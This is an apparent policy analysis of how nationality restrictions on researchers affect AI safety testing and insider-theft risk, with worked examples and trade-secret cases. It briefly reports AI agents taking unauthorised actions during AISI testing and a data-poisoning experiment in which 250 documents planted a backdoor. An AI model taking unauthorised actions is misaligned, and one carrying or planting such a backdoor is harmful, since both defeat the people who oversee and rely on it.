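British testers then had trouble getting access even without an export order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations had tested it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called it the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. But on 12 October Kanishka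 Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute would keep its early access after what Stan (2026) described in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* as a White House hold.

These decisions depended on which government the testers worked for, not on their citizenship, and did not affect Chinese-origin scientists in particular. But they show how much testing a limit on foreigners can remove at once. In April an early version of Mythos had become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August AISI's testers found OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

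### The reported limits at NIST

That counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards during the June dispute.

In January and February of that year, NIST had told its researchers that non-citizens could spend no more than three years at the agency, counting time they had already served. The fullest account is Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). In late March, managers would start reviewing researchers from countries they considered high-risk: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Researchers from other countries would follow, with Australians, Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders last.

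A doctorate often takes five years or more, so the cap would have prevented many foreign students from finishing one at NIST. Scientists there understood the cap to apply even to green-card holders. One senior scientist said managers had advised hiring a US citizen, having a foreign researcher train that person, and then getting rid of the researcher.

NIST published nothing, and in a letter of 19 February, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the agency had left their staff's questions unanswered for weeks. They also warned that visiting researchers "may very well choose to leave before they get kicked out".

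Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, wrote to staff on 6 March that there was no explicit ban on foreign research associates from any country and no mandatory limit on how long they could stay. The earlier reports may still have been accurate. Several researchers said that James Kushmerick, who runs one of NIST's main laboratories, had confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February, and the agency had already shortened some contracts to end on 31 March. Burkhardt also wrote that NIST was still reviewing its research-security rules, so new limits remained possible.

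As of 12 March, group leaders had told foreign researchers that the deadline no longer applied, but NIST had not restored the original end dates of the shortened contracts, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026). One source inside the agency knew several foreign nationals who were "leaving NIST as soon as they can". A quantum-technology company also announced it would leave Colorado because it could no longer count on NIST's facilities.

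Some of these departures were not a chilling effect in the strict sense. A researcher whose contract now ended in March had a practical reason to look for another job, whether or not she was afraid. The strict sense does cover someone whose contract was unchanged but who left because the rules might change again. The reporting relies mostly on anonymous staff and doesn't give numbers for either group, but it suggests that withdrawing a rule, or denying that it existed, may not bring people back.

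### Was CAISI affected?

Neither Physics Today nor Boulder Reporting Lab mentions CAISI. Their sources worked mainly in physics and quantum measurement, and there seems to be no public evidence that the AI testers lost anyone.

The NIST cap probably had little effect on CAISI's employees, because they are likely to be US citizens. Since 1976 an executive order has limited most federal civil-service jobs to citizens and US nationals, with some exceptions. The cap would have mattered more for visiting associates, who work at the agency without being its employees. NIST has about 4,140 associates at its two main sites, compared with some 3,360 employees. If CAISI depends on associates to the same extent, it could lose a good deal of expertise under a limit on foreign ones. There are no public figures for how many associates CAISI has or how many of them are foreign.

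A citizenship requirement also affects Chinese-origin scientists unequally. A naturalised citizen born in Shanghai can apply for a CAISI job, while a Chinese national with a green card normally can't, even though export law would let both see the same model. The green-card holder could do similar testing at a private company.

### The Senate and the national laboratories

In June 2026 two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, urged the Energy Department to curb Chinese nationals' access to its national laboratories. These laboratories work on subjects ranging from AI and advanced computing to nuclear security. The senators' letter, summarised in IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026), cites the department's own figures for the fiscal year 2025:

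| Kind of access by Chinese nationals | Number |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | about 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | about 1,300 |
| Formal employment positions | about 2,100 |
| Uses of laboratory facilities, in person or remotely | more than 5,000 |

These numbers cannot be added up to get the number of people, because someone who visited twice and used a facility ten times could appear in the table 12 times. The figures also do not show how sensitive the work was. Cotton and Lee asked the department whether Chinese nationals had access to export-controlled technology, so they evidently could not tell from the figures.

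The senators cited a Chinese law that they said requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services on request. In March 2025, they had already introduced the GATE Act, which would restrict access to the laboratories for nationals of adversary countries. The 2,100 jobs show that a broad restriction would remove many established staff as well as visitors. It is unknown how many of those people are involved in testing AI. The loss to safety evaluation could be close to nothing, or serious if a few of them have rare knowledge of nuclear or biological hazards.

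### Why weapons-related tests are the hardest case

Most safety tests raise no problem under export law. An evaluator who checks whether a model flatters its users or hides its mistakes from them is unlikely to see anything the government controls. Tests of chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities are more likely to expose controlled information because evaluators deliberately try to get dangerous information out of the model.

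When foreign evaluators test an unreleased model, the company's legal risk is greatest if the test finds a dangerous ability. If an evaluator asks the model to help design part of a missile, an answer that repeats published textbooks is not controlled. But if the model works out an unpublished solution that a weapons engineer would need, the answer may be technical data under the State Department's arms-export rules, and the company may be making an unlicensed export by letting a foreign evaluator read it.

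The company can't easily solve this by applying for a licence in advance, because it runs the test to find out what the model can produce. As Just Security points out, the company may not know beforehand whether an answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the State Department's. Either department might grant permission for most foreign employees, but the State Department's policy is to refuse it for Chinese nationals. A careful company would probably keep Chinese nationals away from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, but let them use the same model for other work.

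Because the State Department counts past citizenships, the same policy could apply to an evaluator who has given up Chinese citizenship and become a citizen of a third country.

How often this happens is unclear. Just Security does not cite any case of the government penalising a company over an evaluation, and much of the weapons information in models comes from published sources. But the company's lawyers have to consider the worst answer the model might give, and even a small chance of breaking the arms-export rules may lead them to exclude someone.

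A company could reduce the loss by dividing up the work. A Chinese national could write the software that runs the tests and analyse the scores, while US citizens and green-card holders read the model's answers. This would suit an engineer better than a biologist, whose main contribution is to read the model's instructions and judge whether they would work.

### A worked example

A hypothetical safety evaluation team has 40 people. Fourteen are foreign persons in the legal sense, including six Chinese nationals. The other 26 are US citizens or green-card holders, some of whom were born in China. Twelve of the 40 work on weapons-related tests, and four of those 12 are foreign persons, including two Chinese nationals.

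| | No ban | Ban on all foreign persons | Ban on Chinese nationals for weapons-related tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still on the team | 40 | 26 | 40 |
| People working on weapons-related tests | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| People working on other tests | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| People eligible for weapons-related tests | 40 | 26 | 34 |

A ban on all foreign persons removes 14 people, or 35 percent of the team, even though most of them did work that raised no export problem. The narrower ban removes nobody. Two Chinese nationals move from weapons-related tests to other work, and the other four keep their current work but can no longer help if the weapons group falls behind.

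The bans would also make testing take longer. If 12 people could finish the weapons-related tests in four weeks, the ten left under the narrow ban would need nearly five weeks, and the eight left under the broad ban would need six. A company that kept its launch date would have to drop about a sixth of the work under the narrow ban and a third under the broad one.

This treats evaluators as interchangeable, which they aren't. If one of the two Chinese nationals is the team's only virologist, even the narrow ban could halt the team's virology tests until the company found a replacement. If both write software, colleagues could probably take over their work within days.

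The example also leaves out fear. Suppose two of the ten people left on weapons-related tests are naturalised US citizens born in China. No rule excludes them, but after watching their colleagues lose access, they ask to work on something else. The group falls to eight, the same number as under the broad ban. If the broad ban frightened them too, it would leave only six. This is a reasonable worry because university scientists in sensitive fields did change topics after 2018, but nobody has shown that safety evaluators have done so.

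### Who the evaluators are

There appear to be no published figures on the citizenship or origin of AI safety evaluators, or of fellows in programmes that train people for the field. Just Security notes that even company-wide figures are not public. Every estimate of how many evaluators a nationality rule would exclude is therefore inferred from data on some other group.

A team of 40 would include about 17 people educated in China if it resembled the US-based authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, but only six if it resembled the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both estimates are based on education, not citizenship, so an export rule would probably exclude fewer people.

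The Chinese share may be smaller among evaluators than in AI research generally, because weapons-related tests need biologists, chemists and security specialists, some of whom will come from government jobs that require citizenship. But a company that moves its model builders into safety work, as Anthropic did before the launch of Fable 5, will bring in foreign staff at the rate it employs them elsewhere.

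The companies could largely work out from their own records how nationality limits affect safety testing. They know which evaluators need a licence, which tests those people run, and how long the tests took before and after any restriction. In their April letters, the senators did not ask how much safety testing would stop without Chinese nationals.

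## What security the restrictions buy

Keeping Chinese nationals away from advanced AI models protects secrets only if some of those people would otherwise have taken the secrets and China has no easier way to get them. Witnesses at several congressional hearings in 2026 argued that the threat is serious. Even if they are right, excluding people by nationality may not be the best defence.

### The case for restriction

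The legal argument starts with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in April that Article 7 requires any Chinese citizen to cooperate with state intelligence work. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, said the law left Chinese AI researchers "little choice but to comply" and that Chinese spies put immense pressure on Chinese nationals doing research abroad.

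In its strongest form, this argument doesn't assume that anyone is disloyal. An honest engineer could join a company in San Francisco, and two years later her parents in Chengdu might call to say that the police have visited and want her help. A background check at hiring can't detect pressure that begins later, so a cautious company might prefer never to give her access to anything the police would want. Because the duty depends on citizenship, it better supports restricting Chinese nationals than suspecting everyone of Chinese descent.

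However, Chinese officials can't enforce the law in California, so they need something to threaten or offer. Citizenship is only a rough guide to who has family or money in China. China does not recognise dual nationality, so if the engineer becomes a US citizen, she normally loses her Chinese citizenship and the duty that comes with it, but her parents are as vulnerable as before.

Mahmood also said that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and he guessed that the vast majority of them are Chinese nationals. The 38 percent figure, from the Global AI Talent Tracker, describes the researchers' education, not their citizenship.

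The potential loss is largest for model weights. A company that steals trade secrets still has to work out how to use them, but stolen weights are ready to run. Mahmood quotes Anthropic's security chief as saying in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect that one file. A company can't recall a stolen copy. Mahmood puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and stolen weights could close that gap immediately. The advantage would last only until American companies released something better, and the thief would need enough advanced chips to run the model. But seven months could matter a lot if the model is good at breaking into computer networks.

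Mahmood reports that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. He cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI and gives no specific case.

An insider could also sabotage a model. Mahmood cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An employee who controls the filters on training data could let such documents through. But a saboteur may not need an employee to plant so few documents, because companies train their models on text from public websites.

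Other witnesses gave similar warnings. In June David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice replied that the US should use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

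The testimony makes a good case for better security at AI companies but a weaker one for a nationality-based rule. Mahmood recommends measures that a company could adopt without considering where anyone was born, including minimum security standards, protection for whistleblowers, a task force against distillation, and simulated attacks led by the National Security Agency.

### The AI insider cases

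Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes how he pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said he moved 1,255 documents in total, or about 14,000 pages. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's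 technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the others stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). For economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Their evidence that he planned to work with Chinese state bodies dated from autumn 2023, months after the copying they presented to the jury as theft. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that Ding had later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

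On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

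In his April testimony, Mahmood said that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts. The Justice Department didn't mention such an encounter in the announcement he cited, and his claim fits poorly with what the judge later found. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone, The Wire China reported. The thefts could still have harmed the United States, because a Chinese company built on Google's designs might have helped China's industry or armed forces, whatever its founder intended.

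A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding away from the documents. The deemed-export rule might not have, because it covers only controlled technology and doesn't apply to anyone with a green card. A check of his ties when Google hired him would probably have missed the danger, since his dealings with the start-ups began three years later. A later check could have found much more. By the end of 2023 he was running a Chinese company and had applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, and a former intern had swiped Ding's badge for him at the office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

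The case of Xuechen Li shows that a Chinese national accused of stealing trade secrets is not necessarily accused of stealing them for China. Li was one of the first engineers at Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued him in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said he had stolen secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI and had admitted this in writing with his criminal lawyer present. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reported that the company found the copying in a routine security review after he left. By September 2025, Li faced a restraining order and a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

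In June 2026 a judge permanently dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he had disclosed secrets in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The ruling did not decide xAI's claims against Li himself.

xAI's complaint (2025) describes Li as a Chinese national who "purports to be a permanent resident of Canada". If he is a permanent resident, the deemed-export rule would probably have treated him as Canadian. A ban on hiring anyone with a Chinese passport would have kept him out of xAI. But the files were allegedly going to another American company, so the ban would have protected xAI from a competitor without keeping any secrets from China.

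Silicon Valley has long had a problem with employees stealing secrets for rival companies. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, to 18 months in prison for stealing Google's secrets as he left for Uber (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). President Trump pardoned him the following year.

| Employee | Charge or claim | Status | Outcome | Would a ban on Chinese nationals have stopped it? |
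|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Economic espionage and trade-secret theft | Chinese national | Theft convictions stand, espionage convictions overturned; he is appealing | Yes |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Civil claim over trade secrets | Chinese national, says he is a Canadian permanent resident | Restraining order and criminal investigation in 2025 | Yes, but the alleged destination was OpenAI |
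| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Trade-secret theft | Not a Chinese national | 18-month sentence, later pardoned | No |
| Engineer at OpenAI | Allegedly hid a recording device | Saudi | Arrested in October 2026 | No |

These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of AI thieves are Chinese nationals. None of the four is a proven case of an AI company employee stealing secrets for the Chinese government. Such employees may still exist undetected, because a trained spy is harder to catch than an engineer who uploads files to his own account.

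### What espionage figures say about nationality

The available court figures don't show how likely Chinese nationals are to steal compared with other employees, which a company would want to know when deciding whether to bar them. The Cardozo study of Economic Espionage Act defendants classifies people by surname, and the Cato Institute's list of spies classifies them by birthplace, so neither separates Chinese nationals from naturalised Americans. Estimating the risk per person would also require dividing the number of offenders by the number of people who had access to secrets, which neither source does.

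Selective enforcement makes the figures even less reliable. Suppose two groups of 1,000 employees each include ten thieves. Investigators look closely at half of the first group and a tenth of the second. On average they will catch five thieves in the first group and one in the second, so the first will appear five times as dangerous even though both have the same number of thieves. If officials then use the arrests to decide where to look next, the gap will grow.

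In April 2025, Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He made no finding to that effect and indicated that he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges before trial, and Ding did steal the documents. But if prosecutors leave similar thefts committed for German or American start-ups to the civil courts, criminal cases will overstate the share of thieves with links to China.

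The figures could also be too low, because they include only people whom investigators caught. Agents trained by a government and paid through intermediaries should be harder to catch than amateurs. Nobody can tell from court records which error is larger.

### A worked example of a ban

A hypothetical company has 5,000 employees, 500 of whom are Chinese nationals. Five employees would steal its secrets if they could, and three of them are Chinese nationals. These numbers are chosen to favour a ban, since Chinese nationals make up a tenth of the staff but more than half of the would-be thieves.

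Among the Chinese nationals, 3 in 500 are thieves, or 0.6 percent. Among everyone else, 2 in 4,500 are, or about 0.04 percent, so the risk per person is about 13 times higher among the Chinese nationals. Barring all 500 would stop three thieves, but it would also exclude 497 innocent people and miss the other two thieves.

The company could instead review everyone's ties and remove the 100 people who worry it most. To stop as many thieves as the ban, the review would have to catch three of the five. That is demanding, because 100 people picked at random would include a thief only about one time in ten. The review would have to do 30 times better than chance, while the ban, which removes 500 people, does only six times better. If the review succeeded, it would exclude 400 fewer innocent people than the ban.

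Whether a weaker review would be good enough depends on how much harm one theft does. The last column of the table compares that harm with the harm of excluding one innocent employee.

| Policy | Thieves stopped | Innocent people excluded | Thieves left | When the ban does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese nationals | 3 | 497 | 2 | |
| Review that catches three | 3 | 97 | 2 | Never |
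| Review that catches two | 2 | 98 | 3 | If a theft costs more than 399 wrongful exclusions |
| Review that catches one | 1 | 99 | 4 | If a theft costs more than 199 wrongful exclusions |

The figure of 399 comes from comparing the ban with the review that catches two thieves. The ban stops one more thief but excludes 399 more innocent people, so it is better than the review only if one theft does more harm than 399 wrongful exclusions. The ban is better than doing nothing if one theft does more harm than about 166 wrongful exclusions (497 divided by three).

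If losing a good employee costs the company and the country $1 million, the ban is better than doing nothing when a theft would cause more than $166 million of harm, and better than the review that catches two when the harm would exceed $399 million. The theft of an ordinary product plan would rarely reach either figure, but the theft of a leading model's weights easily could, given what such models cost to train and what a hostile army might do with one. On these numbers, supporters of a ban have a reasonable argument when weights are at stake.

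But few of the 5,000 employees need to be able to copy the weights. Suppose 50 can, including five Chinese nationals. Moving those five to other work would protect the weights from theft by Chinese nationals as much as barring all 500 would, and it would affect a hundredth as many people. The company would still have to guard against theft by the other 45. Requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights would make theft harder for all 50, and the company might then not need to move anyone.

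The example also leaves out replacements. A foreign intelligence service that can no longer use Chinese nationals may recruit someone else. If it replaces one of the three thieves, the ban reduces the total by only two, and a review that catches two would do as well while excluding far fewer people. A determined service could also get around the review by choosing people with no visible ties to China, although they are harder to find than people with a different passport.

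The result depends most on the assumption that three of the five thieves are Chinese nationals. If Chinese nationals were no more likely to steal than anyone else, the ban would stop half a thief on average and exclude more than 499 innocent people. Espionage data are too poor to show which assumption is more accurate.

### Ways around a staff rule

Restrictions on employees don't stop outside hackers. Mahmood notes that in 2024 a Chinese state-backed group, Salt Typhoon, got into major US broadband providers, and that another group sent personalised phishing emails to OpenAI staff. An intruder who steals an engineer's password gets her access, whatever her nationality. An employee can also help hackers by telling them which systems are worth attacking.

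Spies can recruit people of any nationality, using money, flattery, resentment or blackmail. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber had paid ties to China although he isn't of Chinese descent, but his offence wasn't espionage. If a company concentrates its screening on Chinese nationals, a foreign intelligence service can infer which employees the company is watching least.

Distillation also lets companies copy a model's abilities without involving the developer's staff, and Chinese companies have done it on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. The companies bought access through commercial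 middlemen, one of whom ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation with unrelated requests to hide it. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours.

It is hard to say how much distillation helps. According to the article on distillation, outsiders can't easily measure the gain from a given campaign. Mahmood suggests that distillation may explain why Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. But a limited supply of chips or a habit of copying published American research could also keep the gap steady. Stolen weights would still be worth more than a distilled model, which is an imitation. But if outsiders can get much of a model's ability by asking it questions, secrets held by staff are a smaller part of what the company has to protect.

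Distillation can also weaken safety. A distilled model may gain a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards, and if its developer releases the weights, anyone can use it. Safety evaluators help find such abilities before a model goes on sale. A rule that removed evaluators to prevent insider theft could therefore make the publicly available model, which is the version foreign companies copy, less safe.

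A ban could also make one kind of leak worse. An engineer who loses her job in San Francisco and returns to China takes what she knows with her, including which experiments failed and which ideas looked promising. That isn't theft, and no airport search would find it. If a Chinese company then hires her, the ban will have given China expertise it was meant to withhold.

### Technology control plans and graded vetting

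Companies that make weapons, aircraft and computer chips have employed foreigners around controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may see what and under which conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for plans that include management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular checks that the plan is working.

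A chip maker can log who opens a design file, but an AI company would need to adapt this approach because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Just Security therefore recommends that companies record what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer. Such logs would help catch an evaluator who extracts weapons information and keeps it. They would also protect honest evaluators, who could prove what they had and hadn't seen.

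For screening, Just Security points to the State Department's version of the "substantive contacts" test for companies abroad. The test covers regular travel to countries such as China, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Oddly, the American government lets a company in Britain judge employees this way but does not let a company in California do so instead of getting a licence.

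Just Security would scale the depth of the check to the damage an employee could do:

| Access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related or cyber tests | Review of substantive contacts |
| People who could move raw weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, closer look at foreign influence and finances, continuing checks |

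Many safety evaluators would fall into the second group, so graded vetting would affect them more than most of their colleagues. Chinese-origin evaluators would still be much better off than under the June 2026 order, which gave no foreign employee a way to show that they were trustworthy. A yearly conversation about travel and outside work would be a small burden, but an open-ended inquiry into every relative might drive people to less sensitive topics.

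The Ding case suggests that the timing of checks matters as much as their depth. His ties changed after he was hired, so a company would need to repeat its questions and watch for unusual behaviour. An alert on large uploads to personal accounts might have exposed him in 2022, before anyone had to consider his nationality, and would also work on an American leaving for a competitor.

Graded vetting can't replace a licence where the law requires one, so companies would probably still have to bar Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests, even if they had passed every check. Companies in other industries have long used control plans, so the plans are workable, but this doesn't show that they stop theft.

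### Government help with vetting

The government's offer to help companies vet their staff comes from National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. The memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. Their help could be valuable because the government knows things a company can't find out by asking. For example, a harmless-looking consulting firm in Shanghai may offer an employee well-paid work without the employee knowing that it works for Chinese intelligence. An intelligence agency that knew this could warn the company earlier, which would protect the employee as well as the company's secrets.

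If officials recommended against nearly every Chinese national, a company that followed their advice could end up with a nationality ban that nobody had openly adopted. Following the advice might not protect the company in court, because a recommendation may not count as a government security requirement. Officials could reduce both risks by giving the company a specific reason in each case, even if they kept their sources secret. They could also report how many people they had advised against, by citizenship and country of birth.

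### When ties-based vetting becomes profiling

The weakest part of the substantive-contacts test is the phrase about continuing contact with a country's nationals. Anyone who phones her mother in Chengdu every Sunday has such contact. Suppose that in the invented company 450 of the 500 Chinese nationals do, along with 200 US citizens born in China. A review that flagged all of them would remove 650 people, which is worse than the ban. To get down to 100, reviewers would have to decide which family contacts matter, and a reviewer who is already suspicious of Chinese colleagues can easily find a reason to flag them.

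The NIH inquiries looked for undisclosed ties, not nationality, yet most of the scientists investigated were Asian. Some imbalance is unavoidable, but it becomes profiling when a reviewer treats two people with the same ties differently, or counts a tie that is a better indicator of where someone comes from than of what they might do.

A company could limit this by giving most weight to ties that a person chose and concealed. Ding was running a foreign company while working for Google, and he wanted to copy Google's technology. Neither fact depends on where he was born. Parents, classmates and childhood addresses deserve far less weight and should not lead to a loss of access. If someone is threatened, the company should offer help. This approach would miss an honest engineer whose parents the police have just visited. The company would have to rely on her willingness to report the threat,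 and on controls that prevent any one person from taking much.

The company should also ask everyone in a given job the same questions and check the results. It could take the files of employees with similar foreign business interests, remove their names and countries, and ask a second reviewer to decide again. If the second reviewer clears many Chinese-origin staff whom the first had flagged, something is wrong. The company can run this test without knowing who the thieves are. This is useful because even if a review caught three thieves among the 100 people it flagged, the other 97 would be innocent.

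### Thefts prevented

Neither Mahmood's account of the threat nor Just Security's case for vetting measures how many thefts a nationality-based rule or a ties-based review has prevented. Both rely on individual cases, official warnings and practice in other industries. The benefits are therefore much less well measured than the costs, for which the university studies at least have comparison groups.

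A prevented theft is hard to count because it leaves no trace. The best available design would compare similar companies or laboratories before and after some of them adopted a rule, as the university studies did with scientists. This would take a very large sample because thefts are so rare. If a company would normally expect five thefts in a period, it will have two or fewer by chance about one time in eight, so a fall from five to two after a ban would prove little. A new rule may also change how hard security staff look for thefts, and companies that look harder can find more even when fewer occur.

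Companies could learn more from blocked uploads, attempts to open files without permission and staff reports of suspicious approaches, which should all be much more common than thefts. If several companies pooled records of these events and noted what access each person had, they could see which controls stop people and whether citizenship predicts anything once a person's ties and access are known.
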